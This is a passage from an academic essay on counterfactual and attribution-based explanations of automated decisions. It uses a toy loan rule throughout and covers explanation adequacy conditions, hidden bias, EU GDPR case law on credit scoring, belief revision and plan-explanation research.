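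Under this proposal, an irrelevant feature always gets 0. A relevant feature's exact score is always positive, because adding it to the rest of some abductive explanation turns a set that doesn't guarantee the output into one that does. But the tool estimates the scores from a sample of possible orders, so a relevant feature may also get 0, as Marques-Silva and colleagues note. To save time, the tool also checks whether a set guarantees the output only for a sample of inputs. Cleo's score of 0 would then depend on which applicants the sample contained.

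Attribution scores do have one advantage over counterfactuals, which can mention features that make no difference to the output. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations*, consider a counterfactual that changes five features, one of which has no effect on the output. A method that divides credit equally among the changed features gives this one a fifth of the total, while Shapley values based on the same counterfactual give it 0.

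For example, this could help if the bank told Cleo that she would have got the loan with a permanent contract and no savings account. She might otherwise conclude that having an account had harmed her chances. But the score is calculated only from the original input, the counterfactual and mixtures of the two, so it wouldn't show that the account is irrelevant to other applicants.

### What users can infer from scores

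Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a more general result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. In their setting, a user knows only that the model belongs to a certain class of functions, much as an explainee has a candidate set. The user sees the scores for one input and tries to infer how a small change in one feature would affect the output, for instance whether it would go up or down.

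Their result covers methods that are complete and linear. In a complete method, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline, which may be the training data or a single reference input. When a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method gives each feature a score that depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both conditions, as does Integrated Gradients, another common method.

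Bilodeau and colleagues show that for model classes as rich as typical neural networks, users of such methods can't generally do better than random guessing. The scores depend partly on what the model does far from the input. Two models can therefore behave quite differently near the input and still have the same scores, if differences farther away compensate. So a score of 0 doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to the feature.

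A study of clinical trials concluded from Shapley values close to zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the measured benefit of the treatment. Bilodeau and colleagues, who cite the study, don't show that this conclusion was false, only that the scores can't generally support it.

The theorem does not cover a model as small as the loan rule. Most attribution methods describe linear models correctly, and the proof assumes features that vary continuously, although it could be extended to features with enough separate values. But if Cleo knew only that the bank's model was a neural network, she would be in roughly the position the theorem describes. Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on eight standard datasets.

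They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times to find out. For Cleo's account, this would mean comparing outputs with and without the account, as in the check of the 12 combinations.

Another response is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that ordinary scores fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proves a positive result for scores that cover whole groups. It presents the failure of ordinary scores as bleaker than the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, which it describes as concerning complex functions and offering no clear way forward. That contrast seems overstated, since Bilodeau and colleagues also prove failures for simple polynomial models and recommend repeated testing. Still, group scores might suit the loan rule, where the effect of a contract depends on income.

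### Local and global counterfactuals

Cleo needs to learn something about applicants in general, but most counterfactual explanations concern a single case. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) derive five types of counterfactual from nine formal properties that an explanation method might have. Some of these properties are incompatible with each other.

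Two of the five types are global (they explain a whole class of outputs), and three are local. Necessary reasons are values whose absence would change the output, and sufficient reasons are values whose presence would change it. Among the local types, "sceptical" reasons come with a guarantee that "credulous" ones lack. The table applies the five types to Cleo's refusal.

| Type | Scope | What it identifies | Example for Cleo's refusal |
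|---|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | Global | Values that every refused applicant has | None |
| Global sufficient reason | Global | Values that prevent a refusal for anyone who has them | An income of 50, a permanent contract and no default |
| Sceptical necessary reason | Local | Values of hers that would change the output however they were altered | Her temporary contract |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | Local | Values she lacks that would prevent a refusal for anyone | None |
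| Credulous sufficient reason | Local | Values she lacks that would change her own output | A permanent contract |

Her income is not a sceptical necessary reason, because she would still be refused if it were lower. Nobody gets a loan without a clean record, so any guarantee of approval has to include one. She already has a clean record, so she has no sceptical sufficient reason.

The counterfactuals that CI and CM require are credulous sufficient reasons. According to Amgoud and Cooper, nearly all existing methods produce this type. They suggest that people would often prefer necessary reasons, which tend to be fewer and more concise, but they base this on general research about explanations and didn't test the five types on people. Cleo has no global necessary reason, because it would have to be something that all refused applicants share, and there is no such thing.

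The global sufficient reason in the table would correct Cleo's fallback belief. It shows that anyone with an income of 50, a permanent contract and no default gets the loan, so an account can't be required. The rule has just one other minimal reason, an income of at least 100 and no default. The two reasons cover everyone the model approves, and neither includes an account. If Cleo knows that the list is complete, she can conclude that the account never matters.

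Global reasons are harder to verify, however. Amgoud and Cooper analyse models written as logical formulas with yes-or-no features. Checking a credulous sufficient reason requires running the model on only one changed case. Checking a global sufficient reason is co-NP-complete, so one exception refutes it, but confirming that there are none may require an impractically long search.

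## When several changes would reverse the decision

Ada would have got the loan with either a permanent contract or an income of 100. Asher and colleagues call such a decision overdetermined, meaning that at least two minimal changes to the focal case would each produce the expected output. They think many real applications, including bank loans, are like this. The explainer can then choose between true answers, and the choice affects what the explainee learns.

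### What a counterfactual leaves out

Asher and colleagues describe three ways a counterfactual explanation is partial. It is deductively incomplete because it doesn't state its "ceteris paribus" conditions, such as Ada's clean record, and without them nobody could prove the model would approve her. It is globally incomplete because it leaves out the other combinations of features that lead to approval. When the decision is overdetermined, it is also locally incomplete because it leaves out other changes to the same application that would have led to approval.

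Asher and colleagues show how to remedy the deductive kind. The bank starts with the changed application, which has an income of 100, a temporary contract and no default. It then tries dropping each feature in turn and checks whether the rest still guarantee approval. It can drop the contract, because the model approves everyone with an income of 100 and no default, but it has to keep the other two features. This takes only one check per feature, although each check can require a hard search in a large model.

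The result is a valid general rule, but Ada still can't learn from it that a permanent contract would have been enough. To fix local incompleteness, the bank would have to give her every true counterfactual that leads from her application to approval. Asher and colleagues call this set the complete local explanation.

A list of the minimal changes would be shorter. Ada could also work out from it what every larger change does, provided that adding further changes never reverses the output again. Asher and colleagues call a model with this property "nearly constant" around the focal case. The loan model isn't nearly constant around Ada's case, because a permanent contract turns her refusal into an approval, but adding a past default turns it back into a refusal.

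They suggest that many such reversals, or many overdetermining changes, may be a sign that the designers chose the model's features badly. That may be true of a model meant to capture a scientific regularity. It is less convincing for a bank's model, since the bank could have good reasons to accept either a high income or a secure job.

### Two diagnoses of one expectation

Ada believed that an income of 50 and no default were always enough. We can say that she overlooked the contract, and then the incompleteness condition (CI) requires the bank to mention a permanent contract. We can also say that she had the minimum income wrong, and then the mistake condition (CM) requires it to mention a higher income.

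Both diagnoses lead to true beliefs. An income of 50 and no default are enough for approval with a permanent contract, and an income of 100 and no default are enough with any contract. Neither repair is more accurate, and Ada's expectation of approval doesn't favour either.

Asher and colleagues treat their own example as both kinds of confusion. At first they treat the woman who earns 50,000 euros and is told about a salary of 100,000 as mistaken about the salary she needs. Later they imagine her insisting that her salary should be enough. They argue that the bank can't simply deny this, because her salary *is* enough if other conditions hold, and they call her confusion an instance of CI.

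The choice matters because people with the same expectation can need different answers. Leo submits the same application as Ada. He thinks applicants with no default need an income of 40 if they have a permanent contract and 50 if they don't, so he also expects approval. If the bank tells him he would have got the loan with a permanent contract, that only confirms what he already thought. He needs to hear about the income of 100, because he is wrong about the income the bank requires from people with temporary contracts.

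The formula for CI doesn't distinguish Leo from Ada. They both expect approval with either contract at an income of 50 with no default. We could tell them apart by asking about an applicant with an income of 45, a permanent contract and no default. Leo would predict approval, and Ada would predict a refusal.

If the bank doesn't know which of them it is talking to, it could give both counterfactuals. Seeing both would also keep Ada from mistaking either one for a requirement that every borrower has to meet.

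### An applicant who needs both corrections

Finn has an income of 40, a temporary contract and a past default. He believes an income of 40 is enough for anyone, so he is wrong about the minimum income and has overlooked the other two features.

CI requires the bank to find a change to the contract and the default record that leads to approval while Finn's income stays at 40. No such change exists, because the model refuses everyone with an income below 50. CM requires a higher income that leads to approval while his contract and default record stay the same. No such income exists either, because the model refuses everyone with a past default. Finn would be approved only if both his income and his default record changed, for example to an income of 100 and no default. Asher and colleagues don't discuss a case like Finn's, but the failure of both conditions follows directly from their formulas.

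We can see why by comparing what guarantees each refusal with what would reverse it.

| Applicant | What guarantees the refusal | Smallest sets of features that could be changed to get approval |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: income 50, temporary contract, no default | Income and contract together | Income alone, or contract alone |
| Carla: income 40, temporary contract, no default | Income alone | Income alone |
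| Finn: income 40, temporary contract, past default | Income alone, and also default alone | Income and default together |

A change reverses a refusal only if it breaks every guarantee. Ada's refusal has one guarantee with two parts, and changing either part breaks it. Finn's refusal has two separate guarantees, so reversing it requires breaking both.

Philosophers usually call an event overdetermined when each of two causes was enough to produce it, as when two stones hit a window at the same moment. In that sense, Finn's refusal is overdetermined and Ada's isn't. Asher and colleagues' definition is about the changes that would produce the *other* output. If we count sets of features as the table does, their definition gives the opposite result for these two refusals.

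A defender of CM could say that Finn is also mistaken about the default, since he thinks it makes no difference. CM would then allow both income and default to change, and the joint change would satisfy CM. But Ada was mistaken about the contract in the same way. On this reading, CM covers every overlooked feature that the explainee wrongly thinks irrelevant, which leaves few cases for CI.

Without that reading, the definitions have odd consequences. If both conditions apply to Finn, no explanation can be adequate for him, even one that includes the whole loan rule, because the counterfactuals the conditions require don't exist. If neither applies, because neither error alone accounts for his surprise, he needs no correction. A better condition would allow changes to the overlooked and misjudged features together, and require that every change be needed to reverse the decision.

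Even the joint counterfactual can leave Finn with a false belief. If the bank tells him that he would have got the loan with an income of 100 and no default, he might think the higher income alone would have been enough and wait for a raise that won't help him. Or he might think only the default mattered and go on believing that an income of 40 is enough. The bank can rule out both conclusions with even-if statements: even with an income of 100, his default would have led to a refusal, and even without the default, his income of 40 would have.

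The bank also has to choose which combination of changes to describe. Finn could qualify with a clean record and a raise of 60,000 euros, or with a clean record, a permanent contract and a raise of 10,000 euros. The second option requires a smaller raise but changes one more feature.

### A true answer that hides a worse reason

An explainer can also use overdetermination to conceal a factor in the decision. In Asher and colleagues' example, a bank truthfully tells a woman it refused that she would have got the loan with a higher salary, but she would also have got it with her actual salary if she had been a man.

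A small change to the loan rule produces such a case. Suppose another bank approves an applicant if and only if the applicant has no past default and either has an income of at least 100 or is a man with an income of at least 50. Being a man now has the same role that a permanent contract had in the first rule. Logically, the woman is in the same position as Ada, and a bank that mentions only her income leaves out the same kind of fact.

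The omission is harder for her to discover, though. If Ada wrongly concludes that everyone needs an income of 100, she may find out when she gets a permanent contract and applies again. The woman can keep applying and never see a result that contradicts the bank's answer, because the model will refuse her at 99 and approve her at 100.

The choice between the two diagnoses can determine whether the explanation reveals the bias. If the bank treats her as having overlooked the role of sex, CI requires it to change only her sex, which exposes the bias. If it treats her as mistaken about the minimum income, CM lets it mention only the salary. A bank that wants to hide the bias will prefer the second diagnosis, and her expectation of approval is consistent with both.

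Asher and colleagues therefore add a third requirement, the bias condition (CB). It relies on the notion of a prejudicial factor, P, which they define as a function that turns one input into another. Here P takes an application and sets the applicant's sex to "male". A model has a *biased dependency* on P if, for some change to the input that we can call Δ,

> f(x) = f(Δ(x)) = y, but f(P(x)) = f(P(Δ(x))) = y*

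For example, suppose Δ raises the income from 50 to 60. The second bank refuses the woman at both incomes but would approve a man at either. The comparison at 60 shows that the bank treats them differently in more than one application.

CB then says that for every prejudicial factor P, the explanation must contain a changed case x' for which

> f(x') = y* and P(x') = x'

The second equation means that P leaves x' unchanged, because x' already has the favoured value. A man with the woman's salary meets both requirements. To illustrate CB, Asher and colleagues switch the hidden factor from sex to race and say that the bank must reveal that being white, with the applicant's actual salary, would have been enough.

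Under their full definition, a set of counterfactuals is a *fair and adequate explanation* of the model's output for an explainee if the set satisfies CM, CI and CB within a certain distance of the focal case. No single counterfactual has to satisfy all three conditions. Finn's case shows that CI and CM can make the definition impossible to meet, and CB also has difficulties.

The formula for CB requires less than the illustration suggests. Suppose the bank tells the woman that a man with an income of 100 would have got the loan. The changed case is male and the model approves it, so the statement satisfies CB. But she could attribute the approval entirely to the income, and she wouldn't learn that changing her sex alone would have reversed the decision. Like CI, CB needs to rule out changes that include more than necessary.

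In another respect, the formula requires too much, because it covers every prejudicial factor, including those the model doesn't use. Suppose Ada's bank records each applicant's sex but doesn't use it. CB still requires a changed case in which Ada is a man and gets the loan, so the bank would have to say something like "If you had been a man with a permanent contract, you would have got the loan." This is true, but it suggests a bias that doesn't exist. Asher and colleagues' prose avoids the problem because it refers to prejudicial factors that affect the explainee. For factors that don't, an even-if statement would be more useful: "Even if you had been a man, you would not have got the loan."

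### Who lists the factors, and what happens with proxies

The definition doesn't specify what makes a factor prejudicial. If we replace "set the applicant's sex to male" with "make the contract permanent", Ada's bank has a biased dependency on contracts under this definition, because the model refuses her at 50 and at 60 but would approve her at both with a permanent contract. Most people would call this an ordinary lending criterion. The formula only describes how an output depends on a factor, so people have to decide which dependencies are unfair.

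Asher and colleagues refer to the explainee's "fairness requirements", which suggests that she supplies the list. But she may not suspect the factor that harmed her, and the bank has an interest in keeping the list short. The law is a more neutral source, although it doesn't settle everything. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts automated decisions based on special categories of personal data. These include racial or ethnic origin but not sex, which other EU discrimination law covers. The two hidden factors in Asher and colleagues' example therefore have a different status under this rule.

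Proxies make the list harder to apply. Suppose that among ten women with an income of 50 and no default, four have permanent contracts, and among ten men with the same income and record, eight do. Ada's bank will approve twice as many of the men, even if its model has no information about anyone's sex.

Asher and colleagues anticipate part of this problem. They allow a prejudicial factor that isn't one of the model's features if it is "implicitly definable", which means that some combination of the features picks out exactly the people to whom it applies. But a permanent contract doesn't pick out exactly the men, since two of the men lack one and four of the women have one. Real proxies are usually imperfect in this way, so a condition that requires an exact match will miss many of them.

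It is also unclear whether the model would still have refused Ada if she had been a man. If we change only her sex, she still has a temporary contract and the model still refuses her, so by that test her sex made no difference. But one might think her contract could well have been different too if she had been a man.

Optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with as little total change as possible, can make this second thought precise. We match the ten women with the ten men so that as few pairs as possible have different contracts. We first pair the four women who have permanent contracts with four of the eight men who have them. That leaves six women with temporary contracts, four men with permanent ones and two men with temporary ones. If we have no other information to match them by, each of the six women has a two-in-three chance of a counterpart whom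 the bank would approve. In *Transport-Based Counterfactual Models*, De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues (2024) develop counterfactuals of this general kind and argue that they make counterfactual approaches to fairness feasible.

For Ada, the figure of two in three would show a disparity that the simpler counterfactual does not. But the figure compares two groups, and the disparity might come from the labour market as much as from the bank. The bank could reply that people with permanent contracts repay more reliably. Whether its use of contracts is prejudicial depends on how we judge that reply, and we cannot settle that with any account of counterfactuals.

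### What EU law requires of a credit score

European courts have had to decide what a company owes someone in roughly Ada's position. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 27 February 2025) concerns a customer known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a 10-euro-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment to rate her as not creditworthy.

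CK had an unusually good reason to be confused, because the information the company sent her, including a score, indicated that her credit standing was very good. The company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", but did not explain how this had led to the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that the company had infringed the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

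It remained unclear what the company had to tell her. The Viennese court responsible for enforcing the decision appointed an expert, who asked for the personal data used (such as her date of birth, address and sex), the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also asked for a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the company's account. The Viennese court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires.

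The Court of Justice held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

The Court added that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the Court presents it only as an option for the national court and doesn't say which variations the company should report if several would have changed the result. A company that would rather mention an applicant's income than her sex could therefore try to rely on this remark.

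It would also have to let the person understand which of her data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she must be able to understand how the company used them. The release isn't binding, but the addition matters because the refused woman would learn from a list of the data only that her sex was among them. She would need an account of how the model used it to learn that it decided her case. If the model relied on a proxy such as her address, she would have to work out what the address stood for.

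The list has an advantage over CI for ordinary oversights, because the company doesn't have to work out what the explainee believes. Ada would see that the bank used her contract, whether she had overlooked it or was only unsure about it. The list wouldn't help Carla, who already knew that income counted but was wrong about the minimum. She would need to be told how a different income would have changed the result.

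Asher and colleagues aim to remove the confusion that made someone ask, while the Court sees the right to an explanation mainly as a way for people to express their point of view on an automated decision and contest it. CK would therefore have the same right even if she had expected the refusal. That would help applicants who correctly predict a refusal but for the wrong reasons, whom an account based on surprise would leave out.

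The Court comes close to requiring an answer to CK's particular confusion on one point. If the company's actual assessment differed from the result it communicated to her, the company must explain the difference. Her expectation came from what the company had told her, so nobody has to guess at her beliefs to see what needs explaining.

The Court treats errors in the record separately. A person can find them by using her right to access the data itself, which comes from a different part of the same GDPR article.

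Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It also rejected an Austrian provision that, as a general rule, denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. A bank that claimed trade secrecy to hide its use of applicants' sex would therefore have to show the disputed information to an authority or court that could recognise the problem, even if the applicant never saw it.

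## Adding beliefs and retracting them: accounts from logic and planning

A counterfactual gives the explainee one more output and leaves her to work out which of her beliefs to change. In accounts from logic and automated planning (the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions for reaching a goal), an explanation typically consists of the beliefs she should add and, where necessary, those she should give up.

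### Expansion, contraction and revision

The standard theory of belief change goes back to a 1985 paper by Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, and distinguishes three kinds of change. Expansion adds a belief to those a person already has. Contraction gives up a belief and keeps as many of the others as possible. Revision adds a belief and gives up others where needed to keep the beliefs consistent. We can revise in two steps, first giving up the denial of the new belief and then adding the new belief.

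Expansion only removes functions from the candidate set G. That is enough for someone whose understanding is incomplete, because her G still contains the true function. If she has a false belief, G lacks the true function and expansion can't add it. She has to retract a belief, which enlarges G, before new information can narrow it again.

Dominik and Drechsler (2026), in *Behavior-Driven Explainability*, describe a framework for self-explaining systems that uses the same distinction. An explanation either adds to the addressee's beliefs until the surprising event follows from them, or overwrites the beliefs that led her to expect something else. In this framework, "counterfactual explanation" means only the overwriting kind, a narrower sense than Asher and colleagues give the term.

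Giving up a belief is harder than adding one, because there is often more than one way to do it. Suppose Ada expected approval because she believed that some applicants with an income of 50 and no default get a loan, and that the contract makes no difference. The refusal contradicts these two beliefs together, and she could restore consistency by giving up either. Trying to keep as many beliefs as possible doesn't tell her which to give up, since she loses one either way. But the counterfactual about a permanent contract describes an applicant with an income of 50 who gets the loan, so she must give up the belief about the contract.

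Keeping as many beliefs as possible can also preserve a false one. Cleo believes that a savings account makes up for a low income if the applicant has a permanent contract and no default. Neither the refusal nor the counterfactual about her contract contradicts this belief, so under the theory she can keep it.

### Gärdenfors's definition of explanation

Gärdenfors also used contraction to define explanation. In *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*, Chajewska and Halpern (1997) present and criticise the definition from his 1988 book.

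Someone who asks for an explanation of an event E already knows that E happened, so nothing she learns could make E more probable for her. Gärdenfors therefore starts by removing E from her beliefs. If Pr stands for her present probabilities and Pr⁻ for her probabilities after this contraction, then X explains E for her when

> Pr⁻(E given X) > Pr⁻(E), and Pr(X) < 1

In other words, X has to make E less surprising, and it has to be something she doesn't already know.

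In Gärdenfors's example, someone asks why Mr Johansson has lung cancer. A full answer is that he worked in asbestos manufacturing for many years and that 70% of people who work with asbestos develop lung cancer. The explanation only has to fill the gap in what the listener knows, so a close friend who knows his job needs only the statistic, while someone who knows about asbestos but not about Mr Johansson needs only to be told his job.

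Suppose that before the bank replied, Ben thought three rules equally likely: the true rule, and two rules that ignore the contract and set the minimum income at 50 and 60. Two of the three refuse him, so the probability of a refusal is two in three. The statement that the model would approve him with a permanent contract excludes the minimum of 60. Of the two rules left, only the true one refuses him, so the probability falls to one in two. By Gärdenfors's definition, then, the statement doesn't explain the refusal, even though it allowed Ben to identify the rule.

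The bank could include the refusal in the statement by saying, "We refuse you on a temporary contract but would approve you on a permanent one." The probability then rises to 1. But Chajewska and Halpern's first objection applies here. If F is almost any statement that the listener doesn't already know, "E and F" satisfies the definition and makes E certain. By that definition, "The bank refused you, and the coin landed heads" would explain the refusal as well as anything could.

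A statement about the rule, such as "an income of 50 qualifies only with a permanent contract", works better for Ben. It leaves him with the true rule, which makes the refusal certain, and it doesn't just repeat what he asked about. But under the definition, it ranks no higher than the statement about the coin.

Ada's case raises a different problem. If she was certain of approval, the refusal had a probability of 0 before the bank replied. Learning something compatible with her beliefs can't raise a probability of 0, so under the definition nothing could explain the refusal to her. The definition works if she was only nearly certain. For example, if she gave the rule with a minimum of 50 a probability of 98% and the other two rules 1% each, the statement about the rule raises the probability of the refusal from 2% to 100%. If beliefs come in degrees, correcting a strong false belief may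 not need a separate operation, and the line between the two kinds of confusion is less sharp.

Chajewska and Halpern also object that the definition lets an explanation contain irrelevant additions without losing any power, and that it ignores how likely the explanation is, so a rare disease can explain a symptom as well as a common one. They accept that this doesn't matter when the explanation comes from an expert whom the listener trusts, and a bank describing its own model is in roughly that position. Their objection about causes matters more here. A symptom raises the probability of a disease, but a patient who asks why he has the disease won't accept the symptom as an answer, because it only explains why the doctor *believes* he has it. Similarly, the envelope from the bank explains why Ada believes the bank refused her, but not why it did.

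A final practical difficulty is that contraction may have several acceptable results, and a program has to compute one of them. Chajewska and Halpern also assume for simplicity that the user knows exactly what the system knows, and leave modelling the user's own knowledge to later work.

### Belle's two definitions

Vaishak Belle's *Counterfactual Explanations as Plans* uses logic instead of probabilities and defines explanations separately for missing knowledge and for false beliefs. The user knows the facts and the explainee is an artificial agent with incomplete or false beliefs, which reverses the roles in the loan example.

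Belle works with a list of true facts, T, and a list of the agent's beliefs, B. He uses an operator meaning that B is *all* the agent knows. This specifies what the agent has no view on, so the logic can distinguish an agent like Ben from one like Ada. The agent knows something if it holds in every possible world that fits B. These worlds play the same role as the functions in G.

The definition for missing knowledge applies when a plan leads to some outcome but the agent doesn't know that it will. The explanation is the smallest fact α that is in T but not in B, such that

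> an agent that believes B and α knows that the plan leads to the outcome

In Belle's example, a robot picks up objects and drops them. A fragile object breaks when the robot drops it, and every glass object is fragile. The agent believes all this, but it has no view on whether object d is glass. In fact it is. The robot picks up d and drops it, and the reasoning then goes as follows:

1. Since d is glass, it is fragile, so it breaks.
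2. The agent considers worlds possible in which d is glass and others in which it isn't, so it doesn't know whether d broke.
3. The fact "d is glass" excludes the worlds in which it isn't. The agent already believes that glass is fragile, so it can now conclude that d broke.

The explanation is therefore "d is glass". Telling the agent that d is fragile would have been just as helpful, but the definition only allows facts listed separately in T, and the fragility of d is not listed but follows from facts that are. The result depends partly on how someone chose to write the facts down.

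The agent could also have checked whether d was glass, since checking whether an object is glass is one of its possible actions. If it had done this before dropping d, it would have known that d broke. Belle suggests in a footnote that the user should supply a fact only when no such check would be enough. For Ben, the equivalent would be to ask the bank what it would do with an applicant like him who had a permanent contract.

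The definition for false beliefs looks for a pair, a truth α from T and a belief β from B, such that

> an agent that believes α and everything in B except β knows that the plan leads to the outcome

The smallest such pair is the explanation. In Belle's example, object h is metal and not fragile. Dropping it won't break it unless the robot first makes it fragile by cooling it rapidly, which in this version of the example only works on metal. If the agent has no view on whether h is metal, the user has to add "h is metal". If the agent believes that h isn't metal, the user has to remove that belief as well. In both cases the user also has to correct the plan by adding the cooling step.

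The pair captures a difference that the incompleteness condition (CI) doesn't: Ben and Ada would get the same new fact, but only Ada would have to give up a belief. However, inconsistent beliefs can satisfy the formula. If the agent gives up some unrelated belief and adds "h is metal" while still believing that h isn't metal, no possible world fits its beliefs. Every statement is then vacuously true in all the worlds that fit them, so the agent counts as knowing that h will break. The definition needs to require consistent beliefs, as revision does.

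Belle sets aside the general theory of revision and deletes a sentence from the agent's list. If the agent also believes that nothing in the room is metal, deleting the sentence about h has no effect, because the remaining belief still implies it. He also gives no measure for deciding which fact or pair is the "smallest".

### Changing the human's model until the plan makes sense

Planning researchers have developed a similar idea into working software. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) starts from a robot with a model of its task, which contains the initial state, the goal, and the actions with their costs, effects and preconditions (what must be true before the robot can act). The robot chooses an optimal plan, meaning one that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. A human observer has her own model of the robot, and a plan that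 isn't optimal in her model puzzles her. The robot explains the plan by changing her model, and every change must bring her model closer to the robot's.

Their example is Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. Tucking in the arm also lowers the torso. To carry a block to another place, the robot plans to pick it up, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. The observer doesn't know that the robot has to do anything before it moves, so she sees the tuck as a wasted step. If the robot tells her that it can only move with its arm tucked in, its plan becomes optimal in her model too.

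Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if it makes the plan optimal in the human's model. A *minimally complete* explanation is the shortest one that does this, and the single fact about the arm is an example.

But this explanation can fail if the observer later learns that the robot must also lower its torso before moving. She doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers the torso, so she now thinks the plan lacks a step. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore define *monotonic* explanations, which remain complete whatever else the human learns about the robot's model. The shortest one for Fetch is that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking in the arm lowers it. This leaves out the fact about the arm in the minimally complete explanation, so a minimally complete explanation need not be part of a monotonic one.

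To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts with the human's model and tries single changes, then pairs of changes, and so on. After each attempt, it checks whether the robot's plan is now optimal, and it stops once it is. To save time, it first tries changes to actions in the robot's plan or in the plan the human would have expected. To find a monotonic explanation, the program instead starts with the robot's model and looks for the largest set of differences that the robot can safely leave unexplained.

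Chakraborti and colleagues tested the programs on three standard planning problems, with simulated humans whose models lacked randomly chosen preconditions and effects. When a model differed from the robot's in ten places, a minimally complete explanation needed only one to three changes. In a delivery problem with five differences, it needed four or five. Search time increases quickly with the number of differences. In one set of problems, the search took 2 to 19 seconds with three differences and 48 seconds to almost two hours with ten.

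*On the Computational Complexity of Model Reconciliations* (2022) shows that deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which probably makes it harder than the NP-complete problems. Some explanation always exists, because the robot can list all the differences between its model and the human's. To find one of a given size, it needs a set of changes after which *every* lower-cost plan fails, and checking each candidate set requires another search through the possible plans.

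The 2022 paper splits an explanation into items to add to the human's model and items to remove from it. This split resembles Belle's pair, except that the additions aren't expansions. The observer's model of Fetch is a complete description of what the robot can do, so if it lists no precondition about the arm, the robot in her model can move with its arm out. Adding the precondition corrects a false belief. In the basic version of this approach, the human always has exactly one model, so her G has a single member and she is never merely unsure.

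### What people did with these explanations

Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) tested the idea on people in a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*. A robot searched a building after a disaster, and its human commander had an outdated map that didn't show which paths rubble had blocked.

In the first study, participants took the robot's place and explained 12 plans by marking changes on the commander's map. The 12 participants who only had to show that the plans were correct and optimal mostly marked every difference. Another 10, who also had to use as little information as possible, mostly produced minimally complete explanations. Many participants also added notes in their own words, such as comparisons of the plan's cost with an alternative's.

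In the second study, 27 participants acted as commanders and judged whether the robot's plans on 12 maps were optimal or only workable. They gained 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one and lost 5 for requesting an explanation. Chakraborti and colleagues report that those who asked for explanations were "overwhelmingly" able to answer correctly. Some explanations covered only the actions in the robot's plan. On certain maps, these showed that the plan would work but not that it was the best one, and participants usually recognised this. But the study only compared kinds of explanation, and no group judged the same plans without one, so it can't show how much the explanations improved the answers.

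Participants also asked for an explanation about a third of the time when the plan was already optimal on their own map. This fits poorly with the view that people ask because an output contradicts their beliefs. Chakraborti and colleagues attribute these requests to caution, since the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for requesting an explanation, and to the effort of finding the best route without help.

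They also noticed that explanations of a plan can be shorter after the robot has carried it out. If the commander sees the robot go through a corridor she thought was blocked, she can correct that part of her map herself.

### Models that are too abstract but not wrong

Sreedharan, Srivastava and Kambhampati (2018), in *Hierarchical Expertise-Level Modeling for User Specific Robot-Behavior Explanations*, consider a human whose model lacks detail but contains no errors. Every plan that works in reality also works in her model, but so do some plans that would fail in reality, because her model omits the facts that rule them out.

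In their example, a rover has to collect a rock sample on Mars but first drives back to its lander, and the operator asks why it doesn't go straight to the rock. The rover needs a battery level above 75% to take a sample and can recharge only at the lander, but the operator's model doesn't include the battery. The explanation adds missing facts to her model until her suggestion, the foil, fails in it. Here, adding the 75% requirement is enough.

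Because the rover can't identify exactly which facts the operator is missing, it considers every model she might have, from the most detailed to the most abstract, and keeps those in which her suggestion would work. It then looks for an explanation that succeeds for the most abstract of these. That explanation also succeeds for anyone who knows more, because extra true details can rule out more plans but can't make a failed plan work.

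If the explainee is only missing facts, the explainer can safely assume that she knows very little, and at worst will tell her something she already knew. That assumption is not safe when she also has false beliefs. With Fetch's observer, one additional true belief spoiled an explanation that had worked, because she still had a false belief about what tucking in the arm does.

The search is also somewhat easier. Deciding whether an explanation of a given size exists is NP-complete, but Sreedharan and colleagues give a faster approximate method that repeatedly picks the fact that rules out the most foils relative to the number of changes it requires. In rover problems with four foils, the smallest explanation changed about 11 items in the human's model on average, compared with about 193 for supplying every missing detail. The approximate method needed slightly more changes but took 49 seconds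 instead of 204. They tested it on five standard planning problems and demonstrated it on a robot that puts away groceries, but didn't test whether it helped people.

Even here, gaps are hard to separate from errors. In another of their examples, the human "incorrectly believes" that the rover can send data about samples without collecting any, though the model they give her may only leave the question open. Asher and colleagues blur the same distinction when they use "incompleteness" for someone who wrongly thinks that a feature is irrelevant.

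### What these accounts gain and what they cost

To compare these accounts with single counterfactuals, we can describe the loan rule as two routes to approval. The high-income route requires an income of 100 and no default. The contract route requires an income of 50, a permanent contract and no default. Ada, Carla and Finn each know only a version of the contract route that lacks some conditions or sets the income too low. For each of them, the table lists the single true corrections that would make their model imply the refusal.

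| Applicant | Counterfactual that CI or the mistake condition (CM) requires | Corrections, each sufficient by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ada: income 50, temporary contract, no default | Permanent contract, or income of 100, depending on the diagnosis | The contract route requires a permanent contract |
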